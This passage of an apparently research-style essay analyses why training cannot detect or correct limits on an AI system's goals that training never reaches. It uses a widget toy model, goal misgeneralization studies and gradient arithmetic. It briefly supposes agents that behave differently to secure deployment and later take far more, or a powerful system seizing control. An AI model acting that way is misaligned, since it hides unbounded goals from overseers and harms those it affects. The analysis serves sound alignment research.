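# Why training cannot fix the limits of an AI system's goals when those limits are never reached

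## What a goal bound is, and when training never reaches it

A goal bound is a level of some quantity beyond which a goal gives no further reason to pursue it. Wanting enough firewood for the winter is a bounded goal, while wanting as much money as possible is not. The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for behaviour organised around an aspiration level instead of an optimum. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes the target as a range of acceptable outcomes, with behaviour changing once the agent reaches that range. Such goals are useful in AI design because a system with a bounded goal for output, money or influence has no reason to take more once it reaches the bound. But if the system never gets near the bound during training, this change in behaviour never happens there, so training has no opportunity to correct it.

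Take an agent that makes widgets. Each widget is worth 1 to it and costs it 0.01 in effort, and past some number B further widgets are worth nothing. The value it places on making x widgets is

U(x) = min(x, B) − 0.01x.

The designers want B to be 20, so 20 is the *intended bound*. A *loose bound* is much higher, say 1,000, and an agent with *no bound* has an infinite B. Training consists of episodes, which are single runs of the task that end in a reset. The agent can make at most 10 widgets per episode, and this maximum, M = 10, is the *reach of training*.

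| Bound B | Widgets made in training | Score in training | Widgets made with capacity for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (intended) | 10 | 9.9 | 20 |
| 1,000 (loose) | 10 | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| infinite (none) | 10 | 9.9 | 5,000 |

Below B, each widget adds a net 0.99, so all three agents make as many as they can and score 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. Past B, another widget earns nothing and the effort still subtracts 0.01, so the agent stops. Without this small effort penalty, an agent with B = 20 would score the same for making 20 widgets or 5,000, so its goal would give it no reason to stop at 20.

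### What training changes

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, and after each action its environment returns a number called the *reward*. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot much like the widget agent. It collects empty soda cans and receives +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

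A *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network does on the training data, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning algorithms typically compute it from recorded situations, actions and rewards. The *gradient* gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and training takes many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how circuits in the network gain influence over later actions when the actions they caused led to high reward. Rewards, losses and gradients together make up the *training signal*. All of it comes from what happened in training, and in the widget example, training never included an eleventh widget.

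Several solutions can therefore fit the training data equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's parameters both do well on the training data but differ elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as the starting parameters. An *inductive bias* is anything that leads a learning method to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. For example, ten points on a rising straight line fit a line that rises forever, and they also fit one that goes flat at 20. A method that produces the first has a bias towards it, because the points fit both.

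### When a bound binds

In constrained optimisation, a constraint *binds* when it limits the solution and is *slack* when it does not. Similarly, a bound on a goal binds in a situation if removing it would change what the agent does there, and is slack otherwise. The bound of 20 widgets is slack when the agent can make only 10, because it makes 10 with or without the bound. The bound binds when the agent can make 5,000, because removing it would raise output from 20 to 5,000.

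Whether a bound binds therefore depends on the situation as well as the bound. At a capacity of 500, the intended bound binds but the loose one is still slack, so an agent that would stop at 1,000 makes the same number of widgets as one that would never stop. If a bound is low enough to be reached in training, it can produce an error that training can act on. For example, an agent with B = 8 stops at 8 and scores 7.92 when 9.9 was available.

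### Caps on reward, limits from outside, and learned bounds

Discussions of limited AI often fail to distinguish three kinds of limit, though a system can have one without the others. Designers write a cap on the reward into their code. A quota, a budget or a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) is part of the system's surroundings. A learned bound is part of the system itself, and is the point where it would stop if nothing else stopped it.

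Suppose the designers write the intended bound into the reward, so that the reward for an episode with x widgets is min(x, 20) minus a penalty for effort. In episodes of at most 10 widgets, the reward is the same as it would be without the cap, so the cap has no effect on the numbers that reach the network.

Even a cap that applies in every episode does not determine what the network learns. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, rewarded an agent for relieving three simulated needs that grow over time. These rewards can never total more than 0.75 in an episode, the amount of need at the start. Metoyer then added a button that resets the agent's needs. In a puzzle with a key and a locked door, agents with the button learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs, against 71 of 80 without it. The reward did not favor leaving the puzzle unsolved, since an unsolved episode can earn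 at most 0.75 and, on all 200 layouts that Metoyer sampled, some route that solved it earned more. The experiment is evidence that designers can know the most a reward will ever give without knowing what a network trained on it will do. It is not evidence of an unbounded appetite, because the policies stayed close to random.

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that the agent need not come to value the reward itself. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that optimising a reward does not guarantee that the trained model pursues that reward rather than a proxy for it. Shah and colleagues distinguish the designers' wishes, the blueprint used to build the system, and the behaviour that results. In these terms, the intended bound of 20 is part of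 the wishes, a cap in the reward is part of the blueprint, and the learned bound is part of the behaviour.

That scheme doesn't include limits imposed from outside, because they restrict what any goal can lead to. Arbital's *Limited AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, similarly distinguishes precautions that limit what a system can do from designs in which it only wants or tries to do a bounded amount. An outside limit works whatever the system wants, for as long as the limit holds. It also hides the learned bound, because all three widget agents look the same under a quota of 10.

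A learned bound can be understood as a description of what the system would do if more were within reach. The number 20 doesn't have to be written somewhere inside the network. Shah and colleagues treat goals in the same way. They count a system as having a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there, and they don't assume any inner representation or desire.

### Why a bound stays slack in training

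The system may be too weak to reach the bound. Shah and colleagues placed a learning agent in a small grid of trees and rewarded it for chopping them down. Trees grow back faster when more of them remain, so the best long-run policy is to stop chopping when they get scarce, which is in effect a bound on how much to take. At first the agent rarely managed to chop a tree. Every gain in skill raised its reward, and its behaviour was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became competent, it stripped most of its environments bare and got almost no reward for a long time. It eventually found the sustainable policy because it never stopped learning. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still chopped down every tree, and none could grow back.

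In other cases the agent is skilled enough to reach the bound, but the resource is too scarce. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with keys and chests, where opening a chest uses up a key and only chests earn reward, so an agent needs no more keys than there are chests. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so the agent never had a key to spare. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned nothing and the delay reduced the reward from the chests. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues an unintended goal that matched the intended one in training.

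*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game and sorts its levels by whether they are *distinguishing*, meaning that two goals which otherwise agree call for different behaviour there. Most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are approximately distinguishing, and most with 3 keys and 10 chests are approximately non-distinguishing. The latter are only approximately so because an agent that values keys for their own sake picks them up somewhat too early even when keys are scarce. Real training environments can therefore contain traces of evidence that the widget example rules out by construction.

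A barrier can also keep training from reaching a bound, even one as simple as the end of an episode. In another of Shah and colleagues' grids, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Shields are useful only while there are monsters. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes seldom reached the stage where it no longer needed shields. When run for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, more so than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It didn't always prefer shields, though, and its training had given it some evidence about which to value, because apples were rewarded and shields never were. Sandboxes and access permissions can similarly keep larger systems from reaching a bound in training. Training an agent on a single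 isolated machine doesn't show how many machines it would use if it could.

These obstacles disappear in different ways, which matters for anyone trying to notice the change in time. Weakness fades as the system improves, sometimes during training, as in the tree example. Scarcity ends when the system moves to an environment with more resources. A barrier can disappear suddenly, when someone grants a permission or the system finds a way around it.

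### What a goal can put a bound on

The simplest bound is on the *quantity* of output, such as the number of widgets. A goal can also bound the *effort* an agent spends, the *resources* it uses, the *time* over which it acts and its *scope*, meaning how much of the world it affects. *Task goal*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, combines several of these bounds. It defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by optimising a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort.

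He needed several bounds because a bound on one quantity leaves the others unlimited. His example is the enchanted broomstick in Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which has orders to fill a cauldron. Suppose its goal has a ceiling, so that a full cauldron is satisfactory and nothing is better than satisfactory. A broomstick that maximises expected value still has reason to keep pouring, because its eyes or memory might be faulty and another bucket makes it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full. He suggests changing the rule for choosing plans, so that any plan with a 95% chance of filling the cauldron at least 90% full is acceptable.

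The widget agent has a mild form of the same problem. If it cannot count perfectly, making one more widget is worthwhile whenever the probability that it still has fewer than 20 exceeds 0.01, the penalty for the effort. The figures in the table are for an agent that counts without error.

Bounds on effort have a different gap. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that a smarter and better-resourced agent gets more done with the same effort. Suppose an agent is willing to spend 0.1 units of effort per episode, and each widget takes 0.01 units. It makes 10 widgets. If better tools reduce the effort per widget to 0.0001 units, it makes 1,000. A bound on time does not cover what happens afterwards, so the broomstick with a deadline of one o'clock could finish its job and still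 do damage at two.

A bound on the resources a system wants can be very high. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast a diver's wish for oxygen, which ends when there is enough, with the wish for wealth, which mostly does not. They add that an AI might be fully satisfied by one solar system or one galaxy, which would not help the people living there. They also argue that a system with many goals is only as bounded as its least bounded goal, because it still wants more if any goal remains unsatisfied. This holds only if the system values the unbounded goal enough to justify the effort of acting on it. In the widget example, a second product worth less than 0.01 per unit and taking the same effort to make would change nothing.

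### The claim

If a system can never exceed its intended bound during training, it behaves the same way and receives the same training signal whether its goal has that bound, a far higher one or none. Inductive bias then determines which of these goals the system learns.

A weak system may show restraint only because it lacks the opportunity to do otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human laziness in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* Most people who seem lazy have never had the option of winning a billion dollars with little effort, and such missing options "reflect a lack of capability, not a fundamental disinterest". But a system that has never had the chance to take too much has also given no evidence that it wants to.

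The uncertainty matters because deployment can put far more within a system's reach than training did. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards, depending on the motivation behind it. In the widget example, giving the system the chance to make 5,000 widgets and counting how many it makes would resolve the uncertainty. For a powerful system and a bound on influence, the equivalent test is to offer the system a real chance to take control. *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats the impossibility of running that test safely as the most fundamental problem in controlling AI systems' motivations.

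## Why all bounds beyond the reach of training fit the same data

The widget table compared three bounds, but the same result holds for every bound of 10 or more. The proof depends on assumptions about the shape of the goal and what the agent expects, and either assumption can fail.

### The proposition

Since min(x, B) is just x minus whatever lies past B, the widget agent's value for x widgets, min(x, B) − 0.01x, is the same as

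U_B(x) = 0.99x − max(x − B, 0).

B appears only in the last term, the *excess*, which is the number of widgets past the bound. If no training outcome exceeds M = 10, the excess is zero in all of them for any B of 10 or more. That leaves 0.99x, which does not depend on B.

A policy's expected return is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If the outcomes have the same values for every B ≥ 10, then each policy has the same expected return for every B ≥ 10, and the ranking of policies is the same too. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data. Whether the agent chooses perfectly or makes mistakes, every B ≥ 10 gives its recorded choices the same probability, as long as those choices depend on B only through the values of the outcomes.

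If no training outcome exceeds M, each training outcome has the same value under every bound B ≥ M, so the optimal policies, returns and likelihood are also the same under all these bounds. The *compatible set*, the set of bounds that fit the training data equally well, is therefore [M, ∞], where ∞ means no bound.

A bound below M, such as B = 8, does show up in the training data if the agent sometimes has the chance to exceed it. When the agent can only make whole widgets, some bounds slightly below 10 also fit the same data as higher ones. For example, an agent with B = 9.5 still makes a tenth widget, because that widget adds 0.5 to its utility and making it subtracts only 0.01. The rest of this section assumes that output is divisible, so the lowest bound that fits is exactly 10.

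The same argument works if the quantity is money, computing power or influence instead of widgets. The value below the bound could also follow a curve instead of a straight line, as long as the curve is the same for every B. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves much more general results of this kind, for rewards attached to anything an agent cannot reach.

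### Why more training of the same kind does not help

Uncertainty usually shrinks as data accumulate. If one hypothesis makes each episode's data 1% less probable than a rival does, the odds shift against it by a factor of about 23,000 after 1,000 episodes. But any two bounds in the compatible set make each episode's data equally probable, so even a million episodes leave the odds between them unchanged. The bound is therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely.

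A Bayesian analysis multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. Suppose the priors are 20% for B = 8, 40% for B = 20, 10% for B = 1,000 and 30% for no bound. The agent then makes 10 widgets in every episode, which rules out B = 8 and raises the other three probabilities to 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%. The intended bound, B = 20, gains ten percentage points only because B = 8 was eliminated. Training leaves the relative probabilities of the compatible hypotheses unchanged, at 4 to 1 to 3.

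Econometricians have long known the general pattern. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a Bayesian can always analyse a model that the data cannot pin down, given a proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities add up to 1. For some quantities, however, the posterior will be identical to the prior. He also warns about improper priors, which do not add up to 1. An analyst trying to be neutral about the widget agent might use such a prior, giving equal weight to every bound from zero to infinity. In many problems the data cut off the far end of such a prior and leave a usable posterior. For the widget agent, the weight stays equal for all bounds from 10 upwards, so it cannot be turned into probabilities.

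Training data can still shift beliefs about the bound indirectly. An analyst might think that agents with a very small effort penalty are usually unbounded. If the data show such a penalty, the analyst will consider "no bound" more probable. This shift comes entirely from the analyst's prior belief about how the two traits are related, which data that never reach the bound cannot test. When a neural network is trained, its inductive bias plays the role of this prior.

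### Limits that the agent treats as rules

So far the bound has been a ceiling on value. An agent might instead value every widget equally and follow a rule against making more than B. The mathematics of constrained optimisation covers this case.

Let K be the agent's capacity. It maximises 0.99x subject to x ≤ B and x ≤ K. The standard method attaches a non-negative number, a *multiplier*, to each limit: λ for the rule and μ for the capacity. Each multiplier measures how much the agent would gain if someone loosened that limit by one unit. At the optimum three conditions hold:

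- λ + μ = 0.99
- λ(B − x) = 0
- μ(K − x) = 0

The last two conditions are called *complementary slackness*. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so for each limit, either the agent is right at it or its multiplier is zero. In training, K = 10 and B = 20. The agent makes 10, which leaves B − x = 10, so λ = 0 and μ = 0.99. One more unit of capacity would be worth 0.99 to the agent, and one more unit of permission would be worth nothing. With capacity for 5,000, the agent makes 20, so λ = 0.99 and μ = 0.

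A zero multiplier implies only that small changes to a limit would not change the agent's behaviour. Removing the limit altogether could still change it if the agent's value had a second, higher peak somewhere beyond B. This problem does not arise in training, because every plan available there makes at most 10 widgets and so also obeys a limit of 20, 1,000 or infinity. All these rules therefore allow exactly the same plans.

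When the rule sets the limit at exactly 10, the agent is at both limits at once, and the 0.99 can be split between the multipliers in any proportion. Optimisation theorists call the rule *active* because it holds with equality. It is still slack in the sense used here, because the capacity would keep the agent at 10 without it.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies an observer who knows an agent's limits and tries to work out its reward from its behaviour. The paper's condition for the behaviour to be optimal contains a term for each limit the behaviour reaches and none for the others. The paper also covers the reverse problem, in which the behaviour does reach a limit and the observer cannot tell how strongly the reward favours passing it. In its example, an agent chooses repeatedly between two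 actions with rewards of 0 and 2, with some built-in randomness, and may take the better action at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, it would take that action 88% of the time. With the limit, it takes it 75% of the time, as it would for any difference in reward above about 1.1.

In widget training, the capacity of 10 is what limits the agent's output. An observer who sees only that output therefore cannot tell whether the agent values a widget at 1 or at 100. Recording the agent's returns as well would show how much it values a widget, but not where the bound lies.

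### When the bound bends the whole curve

The proposition assumed that the value of a widget below the bound does not depend on where the bound is. Many plausible goals violate this. Satisfaction may taper off gradually, so that a lower ceiling bends the curve earlier. A convenient formula for such a goal, leaving effort aside, is

U_B(x) = B(1 − exp(−x/B)).

The curve starts with a slope of 1 for any B and levels off towards B. At 10 widgets it reaches 7.87 for B = 20 and 9.95 for B = 1,000. If nothing is at risk, both agents still make all the widgets they can, since one more always adds something.

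The agents' choices between gambles can depend on their bounds even when no outcome exceeds 10 widgets. Suppose each agent is offered a coin toss that yields either 0 or 10 widgets. The toss is worth the certain number of widgets that the agent values half as much as 10 widgets. For B = 20, half of 7.87 is 3.93, which is the value of about 4.38 widgets. For B = 1,000, the toss is worth about 4.99 widgets, and for an agent with no bound it is worth exactly 5. If the alternative is 4.5 widgets for certain, the agent with the intended bound of 20 takes the 4.5 widgets and the other two toss the coin.

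The bound's effect on the agent's choices shrinks quickly as the bound rises. For a fair gamble between 0 and M, the shortfall from the average is roughly M²/(8B). With M = 10, that is about 0.6 widgets for B = 20, 0.0125 for B = 1,000 and 0.0000125 for B = 1,000,000. Even modest noise in the agent's choices would make a loose bound of this kind hard to distinguish from no bound.

A larger difficulty is that the inference works only if we already know that the goal belongs to this family of curves. A goal that rises in a straight line to 1,000 and then goes flat values the coin toss at exactly 5, just as an unbounded goal does. An unbounded goal can also look bounded. For example, a goal could follow the curve for B = 20 up to 10 widgets, then continue in a straight line at the slope it has there, about 0.61. An agent with this goal is as cautious as one with the intended bound in every gamble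 that training can offer, but given capacity for 5,000 widgets, it makes 5,000. Caution about small gambles is therefore evidence of a bound only if some further assumption connects the curve within reach to the curve beyond it. Skalse and colleagues prove that even complete knowledge of an agent's preferences between gambles places no constraint on the rewards the agent cannot reach.

The meaning of "bound" matters here because a smooth goal of this kind has no point at which more widgets become worthless. With the usual effort penalty of 0.01, an agent with B = 20 keeps making widgets until the slope falls to 0.01, at about 92 widgets.

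Where the curve reveals the bound, training may well move the bound in the wrong direction. Suppose the designers use the capped reward min(x, 20), which is a straight line up to 10. The cautious agent takes 4.5 widgets when the coin toss would have brought 5 on average, so it loses an average of half a widget each time. Training that corrects this favours straighter curves, and within this family a straighter curve means a higher bound. To avoid that, the designers would have to reward the agent according to the bent curve they want it to learn.

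### When the agent expects more than it can get

The proof averaged over the outcomes that policies actually have, but agents choose based on the outcomes they expect, which may include things that never happen in training.

Suppose an agent can make 10 widgets for certain, but believes that giving one up brings a 1% chance of ending the episode with 1,000 and a 99% chance of ending it with 9. Leaving effort aside again, an agent with no bound values the gamble at 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 18.91, so it takes it. An agent with B = 20 values 1,000 widgets at only 20, so it values the gamble at 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 20 = 9.11 and keeps its 10. The belief is false, and no episode ever ends with more than 10 widgets, but the two agents behave differently in training and earn different rewards.

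Among the compatible agents, those with bounds below 109 decline this gamble and those with bounds above 109 accept it. At B = 109, the gamble's value is exactly 10. If the believed chance is p and the prize is large enough, the dividing line is 9 + 1/p. An agent that believed the chance was one in a million would therefore accept only if its bound were above about a million.

The gambling agent ends up with 9 widgets where 10 were available, and training acts on this loss. That does not necessarily mean training reaches the bound, because training can remove the loss in two ways, as the value of the gamble under different beliefs shows.

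| Believed chance of 1,000 widgets | Value of the gamble if B = 20 | Value of the gamble with no bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.11 (declines) | 18.91 (accepts) |
| 0.05% | 9.01 (declines) | 9.50 (declines) |

Moving left in the top row changes the goal, while moving down in the right-hand column changes only the belief but produces the same behaviour and reward. The new belief is also closer to the truth, so every failed gamble is evidence for it. Suppose the agent starts with about as much confidence in its 1% estimate as if it had seen one success in 100 attempts, and updates in the ordinary way. After roughly 900 failures, it considers the chance too small to be worth a widget and stops gambling, though its goal is still unbounded. Penalising the gamble can therefore correct the belief without changing the goal, after which the agents are again indistinguishable.

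The agent's behaviour in early episodes showed evidence about its bound that the finished agent's behaviour no longer shows. An agent that gambled on a 1% chance must have had a bound above 109. But this inference requires independent knowledge of what the agent believed, because an agent that declines might have a low bound or might just be sceptical.

Mistakes about the present can also expose a bound. Suppose an agent with the intended bound of 20 overcounts, counting every two widgets as five. It stops at 8 widgets, believing it has 20, and scores 7.92. Training could fix this by teaching the agent to count correctly. It could equally well raise the bound to 25 or more, since the agent counts 10 widgets as 25, and the agent would then finish training with a looser bound than it started with.

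### The condition that survives

Both kinds of case can be stated exactly. For a goal of the original form, the value an agent expects from an action is

0.99 × (expected widgets) − (expected excess over B),

where both expectations use the agent's own beliefs. In the gamble on 1,000 widgets, the expected excess over 20 is 1% of 980, or 9.8. That is precisely the gap between 18.91 and 9.11.

The bound has no detectable effect in training if three conditions hold. First, the value of outcomes up to M must be the same whatever the bound is, which excludes the bent curves. Second, no training outcome may exceed M, so the rewards contain no information about larger amounts. Third, the possibility of amounts above M must not affect how the agent compares actions. This condition is met if the agent gives such amounts no probability, or if it thinks they are equally probable whatever it does. For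 example, an agent that expects a 1% chance of a 1,000-widget windfall regardless of its choices has no reason to choose differently.

The requirement about expectations is the most likely to fail for a capable system, which may expect things to change once training ends. Suppose an agent expects that it could make 5,000 widgets in an episode in deployment, and believes that giving up one widget now raises its chance of being deployed by one percentage point. That episode is worth 19.8 to an agent with B = 20 and 4,950 to an agent with no bound. The expected gain from giving up the widget is therefore 0.2 for the bounded agent, so it refuses, and 49.5 for the unbounded agent, so it accepts.

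However, expectations like these need not show in behaviour. If both agents believe that the surest way to be deployed is to make as many widgets as possible, both make 10. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the bounds to look alike, and a system that thinks hard about the world beyond training may violate it without doing anything that training could correct.

### Quus and grue

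Philosophers know the logic of this argument from two examples, one about addition and one about emeralds. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and is asked for 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits both functions. The sceptic concedes that the suggestion is wild, but asks what fact about the person's past refutes it.

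The widget agent's record, like the one in Kripke's problem, is finite and fits two rules that differ just past its edge. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, the sceptic's worry is metaphysical. He grants the person perfect memory and perfect arithmetic, and doubts that there is any fact about what the person meant. There is a fact about where the widget agent would stop, and anyone who gave it capacity for 5,000 widgets could find out by counting. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein’s Challenge*, argues that Kripke's challenge applies even to sums the person has already done, since past answers do not settle what the person meant by them. In the argument about bounds, what the agent does up to 10 widgets is settled, and only what it would do beyond that is open.

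Kripke's sceptic also rejects some replies that would work here. One is that people mean whatever they are disposed to answer. The sceptic objects that a disposition describes what someone will do, while meaning is supposed to determine what they ought to do. This objection does not apply to a learned bound, because a learned bound only describes what the system would do, and the designers' intended bound determines what it ought to do.

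Another of Kripke's objections to dispositions partly applies here. A person can only ever respond to finitely many sums, so he invents *skaddition*, which agrees with addition for all numbers small enough for the person to have any disposition to add them, and differs for larger ones. Similarly, a system with a bound higher than anything it could ever obtain would always behave as if it had no bound, so the difference doesn't matter in practice.

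The widget agent's designers want a goal that resembles quus more than addition, because it has a break in it, at 20. The goal with no bound is uniform, like addition, the intended rule in Kripke's example. Quus looks contrived, and nobody expects a child to learn it. Whatever makes people confident of that might also be a reason to expect that the agent will not learn the bound, so the comparison with quus can be falsely reassuring.

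Nelson Goodman's example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) is closer to the problem of bounds, because it concerns which prediction the evidence supports. He defined *grue* to apply to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which give different predictions for emeralds first examined later. Goodman concluded that agreement with past cases cannot by itself explain why people extend "green" and not "grue" to new cases. He looked for the explanation in how often they had successfully extended each word before.

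Emeralds, though, have their colour whatever anyone infers about them, while the training data help produce the agent whose goal is in question. If a learning method favours goals with no bound, it produces an agent with such a goal, not merely a mistaken belief that the agent has one. Time t also arrives by itself, but nobody can see what an agent does beyond the reach of training until it has the chance to act there.

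The compatible set in the widget example lists only bounds, but as both puzzles illustrate, other things could happen past 10. The agent's value might fall, jump or wander there, because any function that matches 0.99x up to 10 fits the data. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language models and test them on addition. The models were almost always right on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from the literature, many of which extended the range, did not remove the collapse. A model that fails in this way has not learnt addition, and it may not have learnt anything as orderly as quus either.

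## What gradient descent does to a bound that is never reached

Each step of gradient descent depends on what the network has just done, not on a comparison of the bounds in the compatible set. "The same training signal" can therefore mean two things. The first is that capping the designers' reward at 20, capping it at 1,000 and leaving it uncapped all lead to the same updates. The second is that a parameter which affects only the network's behaviour beyond M gets no gradient from the training data.

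### Capping the reward

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO, a common training method for language models, from the basic theory of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a model attempts the same task several times and each attempt receives a reward. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average. Each update makes attempts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

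Suppose the widget agent makes 6, 8, 9 and 10 widgets in four attempts.

| Widgets | Reward with no cap, or any cap of 10 or more | Advantage | Reward with a cap of 8 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.94 | −2.23 | 5.94 | −1.48 |
| 8 | 7.92 | −0.25 | 7.92 | +0.50 |
| 9 | 8.91 | +0.74 | 7.91 | +0.49 |
| 10 | 9.90 | +1.73 | 7.90 | +0.48 |

A cap of 8 changes the advantages, but a cap of 10 or more does not. The other part of the update is the direction the parameters would have to move to make each attempt more probable, which depends on the network and the attempt but not on the reward. The full version of GRPO also limits how far the policy can move in one step and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither term involves the cap.

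Two training runs that start from the same parameters and use the same random numbers, one with the reward capped at 20 and one with no cap, produce identical networks if the reward never reaches the cap. Their first attempts are the same, so they get the same rewards and the same first update, and they begin the second step with the same network. This repeats at every step, so after a million steps the two networks would still do the same thing with capacity for 5,000 widgets, and if the one from the capped run happens to stop at 20, the cap is not the reason.

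Designers can break this equality by accident. If they divide the reward by the cap to make it run from 0 to 1, a cap of 1,000 makes every reward 50 times smaller than a cap of 20 would, which slows learning. They might also mention the cap in the agent's instructions, which gives the network information that the reward does not.

### A bound inside the network

Now suppose that a network contains an explicit bound, b. Part of the network estimates the value of x widgets, leaving effort aside, as

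f(x) = w · min(x, b),

where w is the value per widget. Training can adjust both w and b. The only training example is x = 10, with a correct value of 10, and the loss is the squared error, (f(10) − 10)². The gradient for w is 2(f(10) − 10) · min(10, b). The gradient for b is 2(f(10) − 10) · w if b is below 10, and zero if b is above 10. With w starting at 0.8, this gives:

| b | f(10) | Gradient for w | Gradient for b |
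|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | −40 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.8 | −62.4 | −8.32 |

Gradient descent moves each parameter opposite to its gradient, so it raises w in both cases but raises b only when b is 6. When b is 50, the network assigns the wrong value to 10 widgets, but changing b to 51 or 1,000 would leave the error the same.

Engineers have met this problem in practice. In *PACT*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2018) put a trainable cap on each network layer's outputs so that they could store those outputs with very few bits. An output below its cap contributes nothing to the cap's gradient. The researchers warn that a cap that starts very high "may be stuck at a large value", and they added a penalty that pulls large caps down.

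In these networks, a high cap made even ordinary outputs less accurate, because covering a wider range with only a few bits means coarser rounding. But Choi and colleagues computed the gradient with a formula that treats rounding as if it had no effect, so the gradient for the cap did not reflect this loss of accuracy. Training can therefore leave a bound uncorrected even when the bound affects the training loss, if the method for computing gradients omits that effect.

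### Pressure in one direction

When reward rises with output, a bound that is too tight always makes the network undervalue the widgets past it, and training corrects this error by raising the bound. A bound that is too loose causes no error, so nothing in the data pushes it back down.

The upward pressure on the bound may not raise it far, because changes to other parameters can correct the error instead. Starting from w = 0.8 and b = 6, gradient descent with small steps ends with w at about 1.62 and b at about 6.16. Their product is 10, so the network gives the right answer for 10 widgets and the loss is zero, but the bound has barely moved. More varied data prevent this. With ten examples, one for each number of widgets from 1 to 10, the only settings that fit them all are w = 1 with a b of at least 10. Starting from b = 6, gradient descent then raises b towards 10, and the upward pressure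 stops at 10.

An agent that learns from its own attempts must also exceed its bound occasionally for training to affect that bound. If it stops at 8 widgets every time, every attempt earns 7.92 and every advantage is zero. Mishra and colleagues prove that such a group of attempts contributes no gradient. Occasional random choices that take the agent to 9 or 10 are enough to restore the gradient.

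So some tight bounds may survive training. The data can still raise a tight bound, but it cannot lower a loose one.

### When the reach of training grows

M often rises during training. Developers raise it deliberately when they teach agents to do long tasks. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent trained first with a small budget of tool uses, then with larger ones, up to 75 rounds. The agent used its tools more in the later stages. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) says that existing schedules of this kind raise the limit steadily to a preset maximum. M can also rise without anyone changing anything, as it did when the tree-chopping agent became more skilled.

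With an uncapped reward, increasing M during training can also raise a learned bound. Suppose the network starts with b = 6, and M goes from 10 to 40 to 160, with varied examples at each stage. Training raises b to 10, then 40, then 160, because a smaller b would reduce the reward at each stage. If the designers wanted the agent to stop at 20, training has removed a bound that was tighter than they needed. Going back to episodes of 10 widgets would not restore it, because the agent would never reach a bound of 160 there.

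Capping the reward at 20 ends the upward pressure at 20 and creates slight downward pressure once M is above 20. Under the widget reward, an agent loses 0.99 for each widget short of 20 but only 0.01 for each widget beyond 20. If M never reaches the designers' intended bound, the cap has no effect at any stage.

There is some evidence that agents' stopping points follow the limits used in training. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), agents trained with a short limit on interactions often stopped early in tests that allowed many more, while agents trained with a limit of 20 interacted for longer. This is only loosely related to bounds on goals, because interactions and tool uses are means to an end, and an agent has reason to use more of them whenever they help. An agent that stops early may also not have learned how to continue.

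### Why no signal does not mean no change

When b is 50, training never changes b, but it changes the network's behaviour above 10 widgets. As w rises from 0.8 to 1, the value the network assigns to 1,000 widgets rises from 40 to 50, although no training example involved more than 10.

The stopping point can move too. Consider a second network that computes

g(x) = min(w · x, c),

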